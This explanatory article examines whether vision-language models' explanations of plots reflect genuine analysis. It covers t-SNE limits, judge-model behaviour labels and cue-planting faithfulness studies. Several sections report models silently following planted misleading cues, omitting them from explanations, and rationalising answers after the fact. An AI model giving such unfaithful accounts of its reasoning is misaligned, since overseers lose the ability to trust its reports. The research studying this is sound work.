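# Whether vision-language models analyse the plots they explain or rely on simple heuristics

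## What it means for an explanation of a plot to reflect analysis

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a chart, a VLM can read off values, describe a trend or decide which class a point belongs to, and explain its answer. For a scatter plot with one unlabelled point, a typical explanation is that the point lies closest to the green points and so belongs to the green class. A model could write that sentence after comparing the positions of many points, after looking at a single neighbour, or while making almost no use of the plot. Which of these it did matters to anyone who treats the explanation as evidence of how the model works, as Feuer, Purucker and colleagues (2026) do in *MARVIS*, a system that classifies data by showing a VLM scatter plots.

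### How a VLM reads an image and writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A VLM converts images into the same form. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models do this. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A second component then combines the lists from each group of four adjacent patches into one visual token, a list of the same length as the list for a text token. A plot of 560 by 560 pixels gives 1,600 patches and therefore 400 visual tokens, which the language model receives together with the tokens of the question.

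The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and begins again with the longer text. In the notation of *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025), slightly simplified, token number *i* of the reply comes from the distribution

P(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁; V, T),

where V stands for the visual tokens, T for the tokens of the question, and a₁ to aᵢ₋₁ for the part of the reply that the model has already written. Later tokens do not appear in the formula, so they cannot affect the choice of token *i*.

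If a model writes "green" and then gives a reason, the reason cannot have influenced the answer. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call this order predict-then-explain. They add that sample explanations in the prompt can still affect the answer, because the model processes the prompt first. The model's own explanation may nevertheless be accurate, since the model can draw on the plot and its earlier computation when writing it.

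In the opposite order, explain-then-predict, the model writes a reasoning trace before the answer, so the trace can influence the answer but need not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the reasoning and a shortcut directly from the prompt. If a model's computation already favours green when it first processes the plot, the model can still write four sentences of comparison before the word "green".

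### Embeddings, the neighbour vote and t-SNE plots

The scatter plots in MARVIS show embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an item, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a row of a table. DINOv2, an image model, turns each photograph into 1,024 numbers. Good embeddings place similar items near each other, so two photographs of frogs lie close together and a photograph of a lorry lies far from both.

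The neighbour vote, usually called k-nearest neighbours or k-NN, uses this directly. It classifies a new item, the query point, by finding the *k* labelled points nearest to it and choosing the most common class among them. The embeddings below have only two numbers each to keep the arithmetic easy, and the query point is at (0, 0).

| Point | Class | Position | Distance from the query point |
|---|---|---|---|
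| A | green | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | blue | (0, 2) | 2 |
| C | blue | (−3, 0) | 3 |
| D | green | (3, 4) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 |
| E | green | (0, −6) | 6 |

With *k* = 1, only point A votes and the answer is green. With *k* = 3, points A, B and C vote, and blue wins by two to one. With *k* = 5, every point votes, and green wins by three to two.

Embeddings of two numbers can go straight onto a page, but embeddings of 1,024 numbers cannot. The method t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) presented in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, gives each item a position on a map of two or three dimensions. It starts by converting distances between embeddings into shares of closeness. For points *i* and *j* at distance d(i, j), the share is

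p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points other than *i*, and σᵢ sets the width of the neighbourhood around *i*. The user controls this width through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has.

The shares fall steeply across the five points. With σ = 1, point A receives about 80.5 per cent of the query point's total, B 18 per cent, C 1.5 per cent and D about five parts in a million. The algorithm next combines the shares in both directions into one value pᵢⱼ for each pair, places all the points on the page, and computes corresponding values qᵢⱼ from the distances on the page. It moves the points to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so the algorithm keeps near neighbours close together. Errors in the distances between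 remote points have little effect on the sum, so the algorithm does little to correct them.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, judge t-SNE plots suitable for finding clusters and a point's neighbours, but unsuitable for measuring distances between points or clusters, comparing how dense clusters are, or assessing how well classes separate. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, use small constructed datasets to show why. The algorithm expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones, so a cluster's size in the plot means nothing, and at low perplexity even random noise forms clumps.

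Adding the same constant to the squared distance between every pair of embeddings leaves the plot unchanged, because every exponential in p(j | i) shrinks by the same factor, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. If the constant is 1,000, points A and E, which were at distances 1 and 6 from the query point, are now at about 31.6 and 32.2. The query point is now almost equally far from every other point, but the plot does not show this. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that the same plot can come from strongly separated clusters or from clusters with hardly any separation. The order of the neighbours does not change, so a neighbour vote on the embeddings gives the same result as before. However, the plot cannot support a claim that the query point is *much* closer to one class than to another.

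Even a point's nearest neighbours can change when t-SNE reduces embeddings to two dimensions. According to *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE* (2026), t-SNE preserves local structure substantially better than competing methods. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma cite a theoretical result that any method with a fixed number of output dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. A vote among the nearest points in the plot can therefore differ from a vote among the nearest embeddings, and a VLM that sees only the plot can use only the plotted points.

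### Correct, dependent, grounded, faithful

Suppose a VLM sees a plot of the five points in the table, with a red star at the query point, and answers "blue". Asking whether the model "really analysed" the plot combines at least four questions, though people often treat it as one. Any of the four can have a bad answer while the other three have good ones.

The simplest thing to check about an explanation is whether its answer is correct. Suppose a model looks at the three points nearest an item, writes that two of them are blue, and answers that the item is blue. If the item is an unusual member of the green class, the answer is wrong, but the model still used the relevant part of the plot and accurately described both the plot and its method.

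One can also ask whether the answer depends on the relevant features of the plot, here the positions and colours of the points around the star. Suppose a model always picks the first class in the legend and writes that it chose blue because blue comes first. If the item is blue, the answer is correct and the explanation gives the real reason, but the answer does not depend on the points. Few models would state such a reason, so reading the reply will not usually expose the failure. The direct test is to change the input and check whether the answer changes. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, apply this logic to models that inspect cropped images while they reason. They replace the crops, hold the text fixed and compare the answers. With a plot, one would move or recolour the points near the star and keep the question the same.

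An explanation is grounded if it describes the image accurately. Suppose point A is green, but the model misreads it as blue, counts three blue points among the nearest three and gives that count as its explanation. The answer "blue" depends on the neighbouring points and is correct if the item is blue. The explanation reports the count that the model used, but it is not grounded because A is not blue.

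Finally, an explanation is faithful if it names what the answer depended on. Suppose the model again takes the majority among the three nearest points, this time without misreading the plot, but gives as its reason that the blue points lie closer together than the green ones. This is true, since B and C are about 3.6 apart and the closest two green points are about 4.5 apart. The answer is also correct and depends on the right part of the plot, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model didn't use the stated reason to reach the answer.

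Papers use these terms differently. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses "visual faithfulness" to mean that the steps describing an image are true of it, which is groundedness. Ye and Durrett call a similar property factuality and separate it from consistency, which means that the answer follows from the explanation. Neither property establishes faithfulness, because an explanation can be true of the plot and lead logically to the answer even if the model reached the answer another way.

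Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to check. A reader can compare an answer with the true class, and an explanation with the plot, but neither comparison shows how the model produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people who rate explanations by reading them are measuring plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is. If the raters already knew how the model reached its decision, they would not need the explanation. Stock phrases make faithfulness even harder to judge for plots, since "closest to the blue points" sounds reasonable whenever blue points are nearby.

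*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires, among other things, that the stated steps make a difference to the answer and that the explanation leave out no critical cause. If replacing a step with its negation does not change the model's answer, the step was irrelevant. Researchers test for omissions by planting a cue, such as a mark that endorses one answer, and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The standard does not demand a record of every internal computation, which no readable text could supply. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, on the grounds that any explanation short enough to be useful will lose some information. For a scatter plot, a modest version of the standard would be enough, requiring the explanation to identify which points determined the answer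 and how.

### When a simple rule is a sound method

A heuristic is a simple rule that uses a small part of the available evidence, such as "take the class of the nearest point". With embeddings, an explanation can follow this rule and still reflect analysis. The embedding model places similar items together, and if it does this well, the classes of the nearest points are very good evidence about the class of the query point. Feuer and colleagues, who counted words in the explanations that the VLM in MARVIS wrote, treat "closest" and "majority" as signs of simple heuristics. Yet when they compared MARVIS with specialist methods for classifying photographs, the strongest of those methods was a neighbour vote.

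More elaborate reasoning can be worse. An explanation that compares the star's distances to two distant clusters reads more like analysis than "closest to the blue points" does, but it relies on distances that t-SNE does not preserve.

So it is more useful to ask which rule the model follows and whether its explanation describes that rule. Many plots can't be used to identify the rule. If every point around the star is blue, a vote with any small *k* returns blue, so the answer doesn't show which *k* the model used, or whether it took a vote at all. The five-point plot is more informative, because a model that follows the nearest point will answer green and a model that follows the nearest three will answer blue.

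The wording of an explanation is often no more specific than the answer. "The star is closest to the green points" could mean that the nearest single point is green, which is true in the example, since A is at distance 1 and B at distance 2. It could mean that the centre of the green points is nearer than the centre of the blue points, which is also true, at about 1.5 against 1.8. Or it could mean that the green points are nearer on average, which is false, because their mean distance is 4 and that of the blue points is 2.5. A model that followed any one of these three rules might write the same sentence, and whether the sentence is grounded depends on which rule it describes.

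Comparing how often a phrase appears across many explanations of correct and incorrect answers does not remove the ambiguity. The comparison may also be confounded, meaning that a third factor affects both the wording and the correctness of the answers and so links them even if neither influences the other. For example, if crowded plots cause a model to make more mistakes and to write "closest" more often, the word will appear more often in explanations of incorrect answers even if the model follows the same rule throughout.

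## Labelling reasoning behaviours with a judge model

A keyword count treats every use of "closest" alike, whether or not it follows a careful comparison. A judge model, a language model that labels or grades another model's text, can in principle separate the two cases because it processes the whole explanation. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used a judge to identify which kinds of reasoning accompany correct answers. They collected 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Seven of the models were VLMs, which answered visual puzzles (VisualPuzzles), mathematical questions about images (MathVista) and questions that combine images with specialist knowledge (MMMU). The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each question, its correct answer and the model's full output, and GPT-4o marked each behaviour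 on a fixed list as present or absent.

Four of the VLMs were "thinking" models, trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. The other three were "instruct" models from the same families, and their training did not emphasise long reasoning traces.

### Behavioral Lift

For each behaviour *b*, Nyandwi and colleagues computed a quantity they call Behavioral Lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

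A behaviour's lift is the accuracy of the traces that show it minus the accuracy of the traces that do not. If the lift is zero, knowing whether the behaviour occurred does not help predict whether the answer is right. The following figures are from the 7,000 VLM traces. Some lifts differ by 0.1 from the gap between the rounded accuracies.

| Behaviour | What the judge looks for | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Lift (points) |
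|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | 98.8% | 26.7% | +72.2 |
| Self-awareness | Notes what the image cannot settle | 93.1% | 31.1% | +62.0 |
| Knowledge alignment | Applies the right concepts for the subject | 76.8% | 23.1% | +53.7 |
| Evidence citation | Supports claims with details of the image | 69.4% | 34.5% | +34.9 |
| Goal tracking | Keeps track of intermediate goals | 68.6% | 38.0% | +30.6 |
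| Self-correction | Revises an earlier step | 66.8% | 46.7% | +20.1 |
| Planning | Divides the problem into steps at the start | 56.0% | 49.4% | +6.6 |
| Hypothesis testing | Considers alternatives | 54.0% | 53.0% | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | Expresses doubt | 44.7% | 60.7% | −16.1 |

In MARVIS, Feuer and colleagues report how often words appear in correct and incorrect answers, whereas a lift compares the accuracy of answers with and without a word. The rate of "closest" is 0.56 among correct answers and 0.77 among incorrect ones. Converting these rates into a lift requires the overall accuracy. If 480 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rates are shares of responses, about 269 correct answers (0.56 × 480) and 400 incorrect ones (0.77 × 520) contain the word. Accuracy is then about 40 per cent with "closest" (269 of 669) and 64 per cent without it (211 of 331). The lift is about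 −24 points, which is more negative than the lift of expressed doubt in the table. This result depends on the assumed accuracy, and would be about −14 points if 800 of the 1,000 answers were correct.

This is only an association, since crowded plots may lead the model both to write "closest" and to make mistakes. Nyandwi and colleagues similarly warn that a behaviour in their results can have a high lift because it tends to appear once a model is already heading towards the right answer.

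### Behaviours that training multiplies

Training for reasoning greatly increases three of the nine behaviours: self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressed doubt. These are among the poorest guides to whether an answer is right. On MathVista, thinking VLMs corrected themselves in 55.2 per cent of traces and instruct VLMs in 4.3 per cent. Thinking VLMs also tested hypotheses more often on MMMU (51.5 against 11.3 per cent) and expressed doubt more often on VisualPuzzles (85.1 against 27.5 per cent). Confidence calibration, which has the highest lift, changed much less and in no consistent direction. It was more common in thinking models on MathVista (58.8 against 42.3 per cent) and less common on VisualPuzzles (18.3 against 24.5 per cent).

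A trace full of "wait" and "alternatively" therefore looks like analysis in large part because of how the model was trained. The pattern extends beyond small models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, seven frontier models from five companies showed a lift of +77.9 points for calibration, −2.5 for hypothesis testing and −23.2 for expressed doubt.

The thinking VLMs were nevertheless more accurate than the instruct models on all three visual benchmarks, by 7 to 11 points. On VisualPuzzles, they reached the right answer in 23.0 per cent of the traces in which GPT-4o had marked a failure, against 8.4 per cent for the instruct models. On MathVista and MMMU, they made fewer logical errors. Self-correction helps models recover from failures. Among all traces with a marked failure, including text-only ones, those in which the model corrected itself ended in a right answer 39 points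 more often. Self-correction has a lower overall lift because models usually correct themselves after something has gone wrong, so traces with this label often contain errors.

Combining different models can also distort a lift. Expressed doubt has a lift of −30.2 points among thinking VLMs and −24.8 among instruct VLMs, but only −16.1 when the two groups are combined. Thinking models express doubt far more often and are also right more often, so they supply many of the doubtful traces and raise the average accuracy of those traces.

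### Labels for the use of the image

For the VLMs, GPT-4o also labelled how each trace dealt with the image. One label records whether the trace mentions specific visual content, such as a colour or a position. "The star is closest to the green points" qualifies even if it is false. This label had a lift of −3.3 points, so mentioning visual content was not associated with higher accuracy. Another label records whether the visual statements are all true. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent with this label and 26.9 per cent without it, a lift of +60.9 points. These figures suggest that checking whether a trace's visual statements are true is more useful than checking whether it makes any.

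Several labels mark failures. One of them, "visual neglect", means that the model missed details it needed. GPT-4o applied it to 40 per cent of the VLM traces. Accuracy was 17.1 per cent in those traces and 77.8 per cent in the rest. Thinking models neglected the image in fewer traces than instruct models did (36.0 against 47.4 per cent) but more often described things that were not there (24.7 against 18.0 per cent). Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that in longer traces the model uses the image more but also has more chances to make false statements about it.

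The label closest to a heuristic is "shortcut", which marks a trace that skips necessary steps or bypasses visual analysis. Accuracy was 31.4 per cent for traces with this label and 67.7 per cent for those without it. But on LogiQA2, a text-only test of logical reasoning, the instruct models took more shortcuts than the thinking models (34.2 per cent against 20.3) and scored higher (58.4 per cent against 54.1). This fits the earlier point that a simple rule can be a sound method if it suits the task.

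The label "post-hoc rationalization" bears most directly on faithfulness. GPT-4o was to apply it when the reasoning seemed to have been worked out backwards from the answer and did not support it. It applied the label to 55 per cent of the VLM traces. Accuracy was 29.3 per cent in those traces and 82.2 per cent in the rest. GPT-4o had only the text, which does not record when a model settled on its answer, so the 55 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of how many explanations were unfaithful. *Reasoning Theater*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reports an experiment with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes could sometimes identify the final answer while the model was still writing its reasoning. GPT-4o may miss such a case if the trace is orderly and persuasive, and it may apply the label to a muddled trace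 even if the model worked forwards throughout. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human raters, that they measure how convincing an explanation is, applies equally to a judge model.

### How far to trust the labels

GPT-4o needs the correct answer to assign some labels, such as "lucky guess" (a right answer reached by wrong reasoning), but seeing it could bias other labels. Confidence calibration should depend only on whether the expressed certainty fits the reasoning, but a judge given the correct answer may rate the reasoning behind a wrong answer as weaker and the confidence as misplaced. Part of the +72.2 points would then arise because the calibration label already reflects whether the answer was correct.

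Based on the published accuracies, about 3,270 of the 7,000 VLM answers were wrong, and the model expressed doubt in about 1,790 of those traces. A model that reasons weakly, expresses doubt and then answers wrongly is well calibrated by the definition in the table, yet only about 30 of the wrong traces received the calibration label. Many of the doubtful traces may have ended with too much confidence, or expressed more doubt than their reasoning warranted. Even so, 30 out of 3,270 is so few that GPT-4o probably treated a wrong answer as a reason to withhold the label.

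Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the calibration label cannot simply reflect whether the answer was correct, because GPT-4o gave it to 94.7 per cent of the VLM traces with sound reasoning but to only 7.6 per cent of the lucky guesses. This shows that a right answer was not enough to get the label, but it may still have been almost necessary. GPT-4o also assigned all these labels together, so a poor overall assessment of a trace could have led it to mark the trace as both lucky and badly calibrated.

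GPT-4o may also have assigned the visual labels without seeing the image. Nyandwi and colleagues list the judge's inputs as the question, the correct answer and the model's output, but not the image. Without the image, GPT-4o would have been unable to check whether a star really lay beside the green points. It could only have assessed whether the description was plausible, self-consistent and compatible with the correct answer. The lift of +60.9 for true visual statements would then partly reflect the answer key, as would the result for visual neglect.

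The checks on the judge used text-only traces. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini, labelled 600 solutions to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Across all behaviours they agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7 to 88.8 per cent of labels on average. Such percentages flatter the labellers when a behaviour is very common or very rare, so researchers also report kappa, which corrects for chance:

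κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two labellers each marked a behaviour as present in a random 80 per cent of traces, they would agree 68 per cent of the time. An observed agreement of 86 per cent would give a kappa of 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. The average kappas between GPT-4o and the other judges were 0.46 to 0.56, which is moderate agreement. Kappas for confidence calibration were somewhat higher, at 0.56 to 0.81. In a manual check of six behaviours in 120 text-only traces, people agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1 per cent of the 720 decisions, for a kappa of 0.902.

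These results make it unlikely that the text-only labels are arbitrary. They do not test the visual labels, and agreement between judges cannot rule out a shared bias. If all the judges receive the correct answer, they can all withhold "calibrated" from wrong traces. Nyandwi and colleagues also flipped up to 20 per cent of the labels at random, and calibration kept the highest lift among VLMs in every trial. However, random errors only pull lifts towards zero, whereas a leaked answer would raise the lift of calibration. Labelling the same traces with and without the answer key would be a more direct test.

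### Comparing answers to the same question

Easy questions may produce both calibrated confidence and right answers, which would create a lift even if the two had no other connection. The order of the behaviours stayed broadly the same within each benchmark, but each benchmark contains both easy and hard questions. To hold difficulty constant, Nyandwi and colleagues had a thinking and an instruct version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 VLM answer each MathVista question eight times. For each question, they compared the accuracy of the traces that showed a behaviour with that of the traces that did not.

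Within questions, calibration kept an advantage of 19 points in the thinking model and 34 in the instruct model, with 95 per cent confidence intervals well above zero. The ordinary lift for Qwen3 VLMs of this size on the same benchmark was 52.8 points, so differences between questions probably explain a good part of that figure, but not all of it. Self-correction kept an advantage of 15 points in the thinking model and 6 in the instruct model. Expressed doubt lost almost all of its association with errors. Its ordinary lift was −12.2 points, but the within-question differences were −1.7 and −0.4 points, and both intervals included zero. Doubt seems to be a sign that a question is hard, but a poor predictor of which attempts at it will fail.

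A researcher could apply the same design to "closest" by running a VLM several times on one scatter plot and comparing the answers that contain the word with those that do not. This would rule out differences between plots as an explanation, but misreading the plot in one run could still produce both the stock phrase and the error. Nyandwi and colleagues accept this limit for their own comparison. The design also does not address leakage, because GPT-4o still received the correct answer for each of the eight traces.

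One experiment avoids leakage because it measures accuracy against the answer key. Nyandwi and colleagues gave a text-only thinking model a prompt that encouraged calibrated confidence, suitable domain knowledge and attention to missing information. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8 to 90.6 per cent, while a prompt that demanded doubt at every step lowered it to 80.2 per cent. On a set of harder mathematics questions, the first prompt raised accuracy from 58.4 to 62.0 per cent and the second lowered it to 46.3 per cent. On GPQA the changes were too small to be reliable. Instructions about how to reason can therefore affect accuracy, but it is hard to attribute the gain to calibration in particular. On MATH-500, the first prompt raised the share of calibrated traces only from 58.6 to 62.0 per cent, while expressed doubt fell from 55.0 to 33.8 per cent.

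### Length and wording as predictors

Length is the easiest text feature to measure. Feuer and colleagues count longer responses as a sign of better reasoning, and correct answers in their data are about 13 characters longer. Studies of long reasoning traces more often find the opposite. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which covers ten reasoning models on mathematics and science, longer traces and more reviewing of earlier steps were both associated with lower accuracy. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, failed responses were longer than successful ones across the ten best models.

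Other results fit neither rule. *Stands to Reason* (2025), which tests idiom detection in models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, reports no consistent relation between length and correctness. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that a small model that checks claims against documents was most accurate at middling lengths. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) finds that on hard programming tasks, more steps correlated with success, strongly in one model (a rank correlation of 0.79) and weakly in others.

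Difficulty probably accounts for much of this variety. *ThinknCheck* attributes its long traces to harder cases that need more evidence, and rejects a causal reading. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a study of questions about what other people believe, errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex benchmark. The type of task also matters. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one VLM, each on a different kind of visual task, and measured the length of each copy's traces on the kind it was trained on. Traces averaged 1,983 words for spatial and action tasks, 1,593 for charts and text in images, and 76 for knowledge and recognition questions. In a benchmark that mixed these tasks, a long trace would mainly indicate what kind of question the model had received.

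Comparing answers to the same question helps here too. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) samples several answers to every question, ranks them from shortest to longest, and computes the average accuracy at each rank. *SEER* (2025) reports that on one programming problem, a 7-billion-parameter model's failed attempts had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful ones. Difficulty cannot explain that gap, although some long attempts may have failed because they reached the length limit. Another possible cause appears in *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), where models often reached the correct answer partway through a trace and then reasoned their way to a wrong one.

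A trace's content seems to matter more than its length. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, the best predictor of accuracy was the share of steps that belonged to abandoned lines of reasoning. Deleting those lines from the traces raised accuracy, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), people assessed long traces section by section. They judged about 73 per cent of the reasoning useful and found that few of the models' frequent reflections achieved anything. A label that records only whether a model reconsidered a step therefore doesn't show whether reconsidering it helped.

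All these studies concern correctness rather than faithfulness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested whether the length of a model's reasoning trace is linked to a form of unfaithfulness, in which the trace acknowledges an influence that the final answer leaves out. Traces were almost equally long whether or not the answer left out the influence. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with an effect size of 0.064 on a scale from −1 to 1.

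A judge model is also not always better than a word count at extracting information from a trace. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* compares ways of reading traces on tasks such as predicting whether a model will soon stop thinking. A classifier based on word frequencies did slightly better on average than language-model judges, though over only seven tasks. Word counts also have an advantage for explanations of plots, because a program that searches for "closest" does not use the correct answer and so cannot be biased by it.

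## Whether explanations name the cues that changed the answer

Counting the words in an explanation or having judges label it does not show what the answer depended on. Researchers can find out part of this by planting a cue. They ask a question, then ask it again with an added mark or sentence that endorses a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

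Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method for text-only models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Barez and colleagues describe one of the cues, a prompt whose worked examples all had the same letter for the correct option. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer. Later reasoning models acknowledged cues somewhat more often. When Chen, Benton and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

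*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the method to VLMs, using 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. The textual cues included a written hint and asterisks around one option, and the visual cues included a hint written on the image and a thicker box around one object. Explanations from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, named cues far more often than explanations from other models, whose rate was close to zero. But even the reinforcement-learned models' explanations named visual cues less often than textual ones, and hardly ever mentioned box thickness or an object's position on the left or right.

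Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested features they had not planted. All the models named the background as a cue they used to tell water birds from land birds. None named gender as a cue they used to judge whether a person's hair was blond, although many mentioned it. The researchers suggest that models name a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If this holds for scatter plots, a model that favours the class with the largest markers is unlikely to name marker size as its reason.

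### Following a cue and naming it

A model that names more cues might also resist them better. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl et al., 2026) tested this with four open VLMs of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models identified the colours of polygons, answered questions about recoloured photographs from the COCO collection, and judged artistic style and visual similarity in images from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. The researchers added a cue to the image (a mark), to the text (a sentence), or to both, without changing the question, the options or the visual evidence. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple, but called it red when either kind of cue pointed to red. Its explanations did not mention the cue.

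Each response has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model follows the cue and whether the explanation acknowledges it. An explanation acknowledges a cue if it refers to the mark or the suggestion, even to reject it, but not if it only repeats the endorsed answer. The main comparison uses the 50 of the 100 polygon scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly without cues. In the last column, the mark and the text endorse the same wrong colour.

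| Outcome | Misleading mark only | Misleading mark and text |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and acknowledges one | 4 | 43 |
| Follows the cue silently | 40 | 6 |
| Resists and acknowledges a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resists without mentioning a cue | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text cut silent errors from 40 to 6 but raised total errors from 44 to 49. Someone who tracked only silent errors would see a great improvement in a model that had become slightly less accurate. Silent errors fell by 68 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 56 to 80). The rise in total errors is less certain. Its interval of 2 to 18 points widens to include zero after correction for the study's 24 comparisons, and the researchers chose this comparison as their main one retrospectively. Even so, the large fall in silent errors clearly did not bring fewer errors overall.

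The marks greatly affected the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 50 of the 100 polygon scenes with no mark, 91 when a mark indicated the correct colour, and 4 when it indicated a wrong one.

The other models and the photographs gave more varied results. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the count with the mark alone, then the count with the mark and text together.

| Task | Model | Scenes | Errors | Silent errors |
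|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

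Errors rose in all eight cases, but silent errors fell in only three, all on polygons. Acknowledging a cue can reveal little about whether a model followed it. Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest example. With both cues present, it acknowledged a cue in all 48 polygon scenes, but followed the cues in 24 and resisted them in the other 24.

Commercial models also varied by task. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 BLINK questions without mentioning them, but did not follow them on any of 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged a cue every time.

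A judge model assigned the acknowledgment labels, and two people audited a sample of 100 responses. The two people agreed on 86.4 per cent of the labels for image cues (kappa 0.68) and 91.2 per cent for text cues (kappa 0.80). After they settled their disagreements, the judge's labels matched theirs on 54 of 55 image labels and all 58 text labels. These labels are less open to bias than ratings of calibration, because finding a reference to a cue is easier than assessing the quality of reasoning and does not require the correct answer.

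### Naming one cue and omitting another

Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 49 errors with both cues present. Its explanations named only the text in 35 of these cases, only the image mark in three, both in five and neither in six. The disclosure rate is 43 out of 49 if naming either cue counts, but only eight explanations mentioned the mark, even though the mark alone had produced 44 errors in the same scenes. These counts don't show whether the model failed to notice the mark or noticed it and left it out.

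Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to state its visual evidence first and acknowledge any cues. On 40 matched polygon scenes, the prompt removed the six remaining silent errors, but the total number of errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, it raised errors from 54 to 62, and the number of errors whose explanations named a cue fell from seven to two. Errors rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, fell in three and did not change in two.

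Warning the model did not reduce its errors either. When the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong, errors stayed at 43 in 49 polygon scenes, but silent errors fell from 39 to 5.

More disclosure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the image better. A sentence in the prompt is easy to mention, so adding one can make explanations look more open while the model relies on the image less. Any count of such mentions, like a count of "closest", should be paired with a count of how the answers changed on the same items.

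### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

An explanation can mention a suggestion without presenting it as a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that this distinction affects the measured rate of faithfulness. The study collected 10,276 cases in which 12 text-only reasoning models switched to an answer that a hint endorsed, and classified the same reasoning traces in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4 per cent of the traces. Adding a panel of judge models to review the traces without a match raised the rate to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, judged that it had in 69.7 per cent of the traces.

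The two methods disagreed most on hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. The patterns and panel found an acknowledgment in 97.3 per cent of these traces and Sonnet in 53.9 per cent, with a kappa of 0.06. There were 883 traces where only the patterns and panel found an acknowledgment, and two where only Sonnet did. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other. In the 43 acknowledged errors in the polygon experiment, the model mentioned a cue in its explanation but did not necessarily attribute its answer to it.

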